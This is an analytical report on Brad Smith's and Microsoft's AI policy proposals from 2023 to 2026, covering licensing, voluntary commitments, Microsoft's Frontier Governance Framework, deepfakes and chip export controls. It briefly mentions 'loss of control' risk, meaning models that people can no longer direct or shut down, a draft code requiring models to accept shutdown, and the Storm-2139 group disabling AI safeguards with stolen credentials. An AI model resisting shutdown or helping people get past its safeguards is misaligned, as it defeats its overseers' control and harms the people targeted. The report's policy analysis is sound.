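The third step is also true, but Microsoft had partly addressed it. Developers would have to use licensed datacentres, and Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, would presumably be among the first to qualify. Microsoft expected developers to have a choice of several suppliers, and its proposal would have let them license their own datacentres. Those options would probably help Google or Amazon more than a university, which can't easily build an advanced datacentre.

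The last step is most convincing for open models. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't check who is using the copies or which datacentres are running them. KY3C depends on a company controlling access, so the developer of a highly capable open model would struggle to comply. Smith acknowledged in his testimony that the effect on open models needed deep consideration, but left the problem for later discussion.

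Several critics made versions of this argument in 2023, mostly about licensing in general. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023) that falling costs would make it impractical to keep others from obtaining powerful models. They added that in a market with few models, a flaw in one could affect many products. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, warned in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that strict licensing would concentrate power. That October, Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research team Google Brain, told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies were spreading fear of AI because they did not want to compete with open-source models.

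Microsoft's best reply is that few developers would need a licence. It wanted to exempt ordinary models, and a company that can afford to train a frontier model can probably afford to have it tested. But this reply depends on a high threshold for licensing. If the agency lowered the threshold to cover the small, dangerous model that Smith described, universities and start-ups would bear the costs too.

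Another reply is that a rule can benefit a large company and still protect the public. Aircraft and medicines need government approval before sale, and few people would abolish this requirement just because approval is expensive or because established manufacturers can bear the cost. These precedents are less reassuring about competition, since Boeing and Airbus make most of the world's large airliners, although much of that is due to the cost of developing an aircraft. Approval also does not guarantee safety. Blumenthal reminded the witnesses of the Boeing 737 MAX, which Boeing had to redesign after two crashes even though the FAA had certified it.

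Licensing also depends on information from the companies that need licences. Microsoft offered to share its "specialized knowledge" to help governments decide which models to cover. A new regulator would need such help, but accepting it would give Microsoft influence over whether its competitors needed licences.

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts on AI policy in the United States about this kind of influence. Experts identified agenda-setting, or influence over the problems and solutions that policymakers discuss, in 15 interviews. Advocacy came up in 13 interviews, the capture of academic research in 10, and the management of information in nine. Microsoft's white paper and Smith's testimony were clear examples of advocacy and also attempts to set the agenda.

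The experts mainly worried that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or rules that overemphasise some goals. A demanding licence that keeps out competitors is a different danger, so the study supports the general suspicion of industry influence more than the specific case against licensing. The interviews also record only what experts believe, so they cannot show whether Microsoft changed any law.

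### Smith's proposals in 2026

Blumenthal had hoped for legislation by the end of 2023, but by mid-2026 the US government was restricting frontier models without a licensing law. In *Microsoft's Brad Smith on Washington's AI policy*, Nolan (2026) reported for Fortune that the Commerce Department used export controls in June to force Anthropic to withdraw two models over a cybersecurity risk. Weeks later, officials pressed OpenAI to limit early access to another model. An executive order in June had created a voluntary review before release and explicitly avoided licensing.

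In the same article, published on 9 July, Smith said the government had been right to act on the risk but had only one tool, export controls. He called the situation "regulation without transparent or complete rules" and complained that businesses could not plan. Microsoft had a commercial reason to want predictable rules, because foreign customers would not buy American services that the government might suddenly cut off. Even so, his argument for a law was stronger than in 2023, since companies already faced government restrictions on new models and a statute could at least specify which models needed review and what companies had to prove.

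Smith was more specific in a BBC podcast released on 11 October. He asked for an emergency brake, mandatory incident reports and government approval before release, according to *Microsoft's Brad Smith says AI needs global safety rules, led by UK* (Constantin, 2026). He considered approval the most important of the three. He said voluntary pledges were a good step but no longer enough.

| Subject | White paper, May 2023 | Smith, October 2026 |
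|---|---|---|
| Emergency brake | For high-risk systems that control critical infrastructure; in the application and the datacentre | Also for systems that control autonomous devices; at the companies running the models and in the cloud |
| Incident reports | Licensed developers share important safety information with the regulator | Companies must write reports and tell victims when an AI agent breaks into their systems |
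| Approval before release | A new agency licenses highly capable models | Government evaluators approve frontier models |
| International rules | Cooperation between countries with shared safety goals | Global rules, with Britain taking the lead |
| Datacentre licences and KY3C | Central to enforcement | Not among the three measures |

Approval before release would work much like the licence to deploy that Smith had described to Ossoff. The duty to inform victims is the clearest addition and resembles existing laws on data breaches. Leaving out datacentre licences would weaken the accusation that Microsoft wants to use regulation to push customers into its own cloud, although a mandatory brake in the cloud would still require some rules for datacentres.

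Smith wanted Britain to lead because he thought its AI Security Institute was the best in the world at testing models. The institute does not yet have the power his plan would require. It sees models before release under voluntary agreements, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI is less regulated than a carton of milk, Microsoft president warns*. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, has said the country would consider regulating advanced models if those agreements proved insufficient.

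Rishi Sunak, whose government founded the institute, now advises both Microsoft and Anthropic, as Smith mentioned when he interviewed Sunak on his podcast, Tools and Weapons. Critics of industry influence therefore have reason to ask who would choose the evaluators and set their standards, though the connection doesn't discredit the institute's tests.

Smith made these proposals to the BBC and repeated his call for safety standards to reporters in Dublin on 13 October. The press reports do not cite an On the Issues post, and it is unconfirmed whether the blog also published the three measures. In 2023 readers could check the speeches against a white paper that set out licence conditions and possible thresholds. The October 2026 reports do not specify which models would count as frontier models, what evaluators would test or whether developers of open models would need approval.

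## Voluntary commitments and the case for AI growth

Eight months before Smith told the BBC that voluntary pledges were no longer enough, he sounded more confident in them. Hersey (2026), in *Microsoft president says AI firms know the right thing to do*, covered his appearance at the India AI Impact Summit for the regulatory news service MLex. Hersey paraphrased Smith as saying that AI companies know the right thing to do while governments debate legislation, and that they do not need laws to do it in areas such as child safety and the future of work.

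This is a blunt version of Microsoft's third position on AI policy, in which companies bind themselves with public promises while governments punish people who misuse AI and remove obstacles to its adoption. The main argument for it is that companies can act faster than legislators. A company can rewrite its rules for a new kind of model within months, but Congress had passed no licensing law by mid-2026, three years after Smith asked for one. Companies also know more about their unreleased models than legislators do. Microsoft's 2026 transparency report mentioned concern that "overly broad or prescriptive regulation could slow innovation and adoption," though it added that gaps in regulation could undermine trust.

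The argument assumes that everyone agrees on what the right thing is. Child safety is an awkward example, because Smith declined in 2023 to promise Senator Hawley a higher minimum age for the Bing chatbot. He also argued in 2018 that competition pushes companies to lower their standards, and a promise does not restrain a rival that has not made it.

### The White House commitments

On 21 July 2023, Microsoft and six other companies made eight promises to the White House, and Smith announced them on the blog that day. The companies would test powerful models before release, with outside help, and share information about risks. They would protect model weights, reward outsiders who reported flaws, mark AI-generated sound and images, and publish what their models could and could not do. They would also research social risks and work on problems such as climate change. The promises were to last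 until regulations on the same issues took effect.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no tests and applied them to the 16 companies that eventually signed. It counted only evidence the companies had published by the end of 2024. Microsoft passed 22 of the 30 tests (73.3 percent), ranking fourth behind OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The average across all 16 companies was 53 percent.

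Microsoft did relatively well on protecting model weights, passing two of three tests while 11 companies passed none. But only OpenAI and Anthropic earned credit for sharing non-public information with the government, or for testing against every kind of risk the promises named. Microsoft also got no credit for giving its trust and safety teams enough resources or authority.

A company may fail a test only because it published no evidence, or pass one for something it would have done anyway. Wang and colleagues blamed the design of the scheme, which had no way to monitor the promises. Microsoft may do better now on cooperation with government, since its *Responsible AI in 2026* describes joint work on testing methods with government institutes in the United States, Britain, Australia and Singapore.

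In July 2023 Microsoft, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that publishes technical guidance on safety. That September Microsoft promised to defend business customers against copyright claims over the output of its Copilot assistants, and to pay any damages, provided the customers had used the built-in filters. In its AI Access Principles of February 2024, it promised other developers broad access to its AI infrastructure and tools. Competition regulators were examining its partnership with OpenAI at the time.

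### The Frontier Governance Framework

In May 2024, Microsoft and fifteen other developers promised governments they would publish rules for managing the most serious risks of advanced models. Microsoft published its rules in February 2025 and revised them a year later. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) tracks five capabilities: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; offensive cyber operations; advanced autonomy; loss of control, meaning people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down; and harmful manipulation of people at scale.

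Microsoft first runs general tests of skills such as scientific reasoning, planning and software engineering. If a model performs at the frontier, testers then assess it more deeply and try to draw out its full abilities, for instance by giving it tools or training it further on the dangerous task. They rate the model low, medium, high or critical on each capability.

| Level | Weapons | Cyberattacks | Autonomy | What follows |
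|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Gives only public information | Cannot meaningfully plan or carry out an attack | Basic tasks that take a person under an hour | Release under Microsoft's ordinary AI rules |
| Medium | Gives an expert some help with a known threat | Partly automates simple attacks such as phishing | Tasks of a few hours, with human correction | Release under Microsoft's ordinary AI rules |
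| High | Helps an expert with a new threat, or a moderately skilled person with a known one | Helps a low-to-medium-skilled attacker cause severe disruption | Several days' general work, or most coding at expert level | More review, safeguards and security before release |
| Critical | Helps an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or a low-skilled person use a known one | Helps a low-skilled attacker exploit major flaws, or an expert breach hardened targets | Automates AI research at a fraction of the labour cost | As for high, with the strictest security |

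Safeguards must reduce a model's risk from high or critical to medium or low before release. If they cannot, Microsoft says it "will pause development and deployment" until better safeguards exist. The promise is firm, but Microsoft's own executives or their delegates judge whether the safeguards have worked. The company has not yet set thresholds for loss of control or manipulation, so it is unclear what result would trigger a pause in those areas.

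The framework is also limited to models that Microsoft develops and other companies' models that it substantially retrains. Microsoft sells access to many models from OpenAI and other developers, and customers who use those mostly depend on the developer's own promises.

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) was stricter in some respects than the 2026 version. It required a new deep assessment at least every six months, whereas the 2026 version requires one only after a material change in the deployed model's risks. Microsoft also now reviews the framework every twelve months instead of every six. It explained in a change log that it was following new laws and industry standards. It also said in its transparency report that the changes "do not reflect shifts in operational policy," which may be true, although its written commitments on these points are weaker.

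Other changes strengthened the framework. Microsoft added the last two capabilities and promised to publish material revisions within 30 days. It also tied the framework's scope to the laws of the European Union, California and New York, which may bring in more models. The 2025 version automatically covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, but EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risk at a tenth of that amount.

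The nonprofit SaferAI graded twelve companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*). Microsoft scored 18 percent overall, which was the median, and Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent. Microsoft tied for the lowest score on identifying risks, at 7 percent, but had the third-highest score on treating them, at 28 percent.

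These scores measure written commitments against a deliberately demanding standard, not how safely a company behaves. They also predate the 2026 revision, in which Microsoft described how it looks for unknown risks and models the ways they could cause harm. Stelling and colleagues had marked companies down on both points, so the low score for identifying risks may be out of date.

Microsoft published another set of rules in September 2026, a draft code of conduct that requires its own models to accept shutdown. Whether the draft appeared on On the Issues is unconfirmed.

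### The transparency reports

Microsoft promised in May 2023 to report every year on how it governs AI, and has done so. In its first report, in May 2024, the company counted more than 400 employees working on responsible AI and about 300 reviews of sensitive uses in 2023. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) identified health care and the sciences as growing sources of such reviews.

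According to the 2026 edition, Microsoft checked nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release in the year to June 2026, in addition to the 450 or more sensitive-use reviews. More than 30 percent of the sensitive-use cases involved agents. Microsoft's red team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, carried out more than 100 operations in 2025.

These numbers show that the review system is busy and that its work has grown since 2023. They are less useful for judging whether it is strict, because the headline figures count only the reviews and not how many of them delayed, changed or stopped a release. Microsoft does have some outside confirmation, because several of its products, including Microsoft 365 Copilot, are certified under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. To award a certificate, an auditor checks that the company has a working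 management process, but does not establish that its products are safe.

### Deepfakes, elections and Storm-2139

In 2024, when dozens of countries held national elections, Smith wrote several posts about deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video made with AI). On 16 February he announced that Microsoft and 19 other technology companies had signed an accord in Munich against deceptive AI content in that year's elections. The signatories agreed to develop ways to detect and label such content and to respond when it spread on their services. The accord had no penalties and did not require them to remove all such content.

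On 30 July, Smith asked Congress for a "deepfake fraud statute" that would let prosecutors charge people who use AI-generated fakes to steal. It would apply to the fraudsters rather than the companies whose tools they used. Prosecutors could already bring many of these cases under the federal wire fraud law, so the new statute would mainly have removed doubts about how older law applies.

In the same post, Smith also asked lawmakers to update the laws on child sexual abuse material and on intimate images shared without consent, and to require AI providers to label synthetic content. The labelling rule would have applied to Microsoft too, but with little extra burden, since the company had helped found the industry group that writes the leading technical standard for such labels.

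Congress acted on part of this in May 2025 with the Take It Down Act, which made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and gave platforms 48 hours to remove them after a complaint. The act does not cover fraud, and Congress had not passed a general deepfake fraud statute by the end of 2025. Whether it has done so since is unconfirmed.

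In December 2024, Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit sued a group it calls Storm-2139 in federal court in Virginia. According to the company, members collected customers' login credentials that had leaked online, used them to get into AI services including Microsoft's, and disabled the safeguards. They then sold access to others, who made harmful material such as fake sexual images of celebrities.

The court let Microsoft seize a website at the centre of the operation. In February 2025 the company named four alleged developers, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and said it was preparing to refer suspects to prosecutors.

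The case supports the view that governments can go after abusers under existing laws. But a lawsuit begins after the harm, and defendants in Iran or Vietnam are hard to bring before an American court. The safeguards had failed before the lawsuit, and neither it nor a fraud statute would require a company to build better ones.

### Growth and the fight over chip exports

Smith changed the tone of his requests to government before Donald Trump returned to the presidency. In *The golden opportunity for American AI*, which Microsoft published on 3 January 2025, he argued that the United States must not let "heavy-handed regulations" hold back its companies. He asked for more public money for basic research, a national plan to teach AI skills, and export controls that would let American companies expand quickly abroad. Microsoft was on course to spend about $80 billion on AI datacentres that financial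 year, more than half of it in the United States.

Smith based his case for growth on the history of electricity and other general-purpose technologies, which improved productivity across whole economies. He argued that the countries that spread a technology fastest gained the most, even when they had not invented it. He also cited Huawei, whose subsidised equipment became the backbone of many countries' telecommunications networks, and warned that a country that builds on Chinese AI will probably stay with it.

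The immediate obstacle was the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration had issued in its last days. As GZERO Media explained, the rule sorted countries into three tiers. Close allies faced few limits on American AI chips, rivals such as China could buy none, and a large middle group faced caps. According to the GAO, Congress's auditing agency, the rule also required licences to export the weights of the most advanced models.

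Smith criticised the caps on 27 February in Microsoft's *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep in the global AI race*. The middle tier included Poland, Switzerland, India, Israel and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), where Microsoft had large operations or plans, and limits on quantity there would also limit its sales. Customers in these countries, he wrote, were unsure whether they could buy enough computing power in future and would turn to China. He wanted to keep the rule's security standards for datacentres and its limits on who could use them. This was consistent with the similar datacentre licences and customer checks that Microsoft had proposed in 2023.

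Smith repeated the request to the Senate Commerce Committee on 8 May. In *Winning the AI race*, he told the senators that the country also needed faster permits for power lines and datacentres, open government data for training AI, and half a million new electricians over ten years. He had asked another Senate committee to license powerful models in September 2023, but he did not mention the idea in his written testimony this time.

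Five days later the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) criticized the rule, much as Smith had, for demoting dozens of friendly countries to a second tier. The timing does not prove that Microsoft changed the outcome, because other companies had also lobbied against the rule and the new administration had its own reasons to drop a Biden policy.

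The law firm Baker McKenzie wrote in early 2026 that the government had still not formally rescinded the rule. Another firm, Pillsbury, warned that companies were still at risk because the government has five years to pursue export violations. The Commerce Department also drafted a rule requiring its approval for AI chip exports anywhere in the world, but withdrew it in March, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). Microsoft had avoided the caps but had not gotten the clear replacement it wanted.

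### The case for the caps

Supporters of the caps wanted to control where the world's computing power ended up. In *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, the law firm Jenner & Block wrote that the rule aimed to keep the means of building advanced AI from adversaries and to keep most AI datacentres in the United States and allied countries. The firm thought these concerns were just as relevant after the government abandoned the rule.

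Security standards alone do not remove all the risks of exporting AI chips. An inspector can check that a datacentre has good locks and honest customers, but a foreign government could later change its policy or seize the site, and smuggled chips may never reach an inspected datacentre. A cap on exports limits the damage if inspections fail, while Microsoft's proposal to keep the standards and drop the caps relies on inspections working. Anthropic, which unlike Microsoft does not sell cloud infrastructure, asked the US government in April 2025 to keep the AI diffusion rule and reduce the number of chips that middle-tier countries could buy without a licence.

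Smith's answer, that buyers would turn to China, is strongest if Chinese suppliers can offer enough good chips. If they cannot, most customers would probably wait for American ones, and the caps would do less harm than he suggested. His comparison with Huawei is also uncertain. A business can switch AI models more easily than a country can replace its mobile network, although datacentres are harder to replace.

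### The UAE, Europe and the AI divide

In *Microsoft's $15.2 billion USD investment in the UAE*, Microsoft put its spending in the country from 2023 to 2029 at $15.2 billion, including a $1.5 billion stake in G42, the UAE's state-backed AI company. Under Biden, Microsoft had obtained licences to bring in chips equal to 21,500 of Nvidia's A100 processors. In September 2025 the Trump administration approved the equivalent of 60,400 more, which could almost quadruple the total. The Associated Press pointed out in *Microsoft to send Nvidia’s top AI chips to the UAE* (2025) that Trump had said such chips would not leave the United States.

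In January 2024 the Republican chair of the House committee on China asked the Commerce Department to consider restricting G42 over its links to Chinese firms. Microsoft responded with a binding agreement with G42 on security, export controls and customer checks, made in consultation with both governments. This is a stronger safeguard than a public pledge, because each company can hold the other to it. However, both companies profit from the partnership, and Smith joined G42's board in 2024, according to Semafor's *Microsoft expands in UAE with $15.2B in investment* (2025). He therefore argues for chip exports to the Gulf while serving as a director of one of the main beneficiaries.

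European customers worried that Washington might cut off their access to Microsoft's cloud services. On 30 April 2025 Smith announced five commitments to Europe. Microsoft would expand its datacentre capacity there by 40 percent in two years, and it would fight in court any government order to suspend its cloud services in Europe. It offered to write the promise to go to court into its contracts with European governments, which makes that promise easier to enforce than most of its pledges, though Microsoft could still lose the case. The commitments also covered privacy, but American law limits what Microsoft can guarantee. In June, a Microsoft France executive told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never reach US authorities without France's consent.

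Poorer countries struggle to get AI at all. On 17 February 2026, the day before Hersey's report from India, Smith and Crampton published "We need to act with urgency to address the growing AI divide." Microsoft announced $50 billion of investment in the Global South that week, and Hersey reported that Smith called the sum "not nearly enough." Microsoft has also done some work on languages that AI systems handle badly, a problem that money for datacentres does not solve. Its 2026 transparency report describes a public ranking of speech recognition systems that began with 39 African languages.

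### Fewer titles about governing AI

The titles of Smith's posts show the change of emphasis. Of the twelve posts Microsoft lists from October 2022 to September 2023, four are about governing AI or making it safe, including "How do we best govern AI?" None of the twelve listed from September 2025 to July 2026 proposes an AI law, and several announce investments, such as $30 billion in Britain and $19 billion in Canada.

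Titles are a rough measure, since a post about investment can contain a request for legislation. The archive may also be incomplete, because the earlier list omits Smith's June 2023 post on European AI rules. Still, the comparison fits his remark to Nolan in July 2026 that "everyone is reluctant to say there should be regulation."
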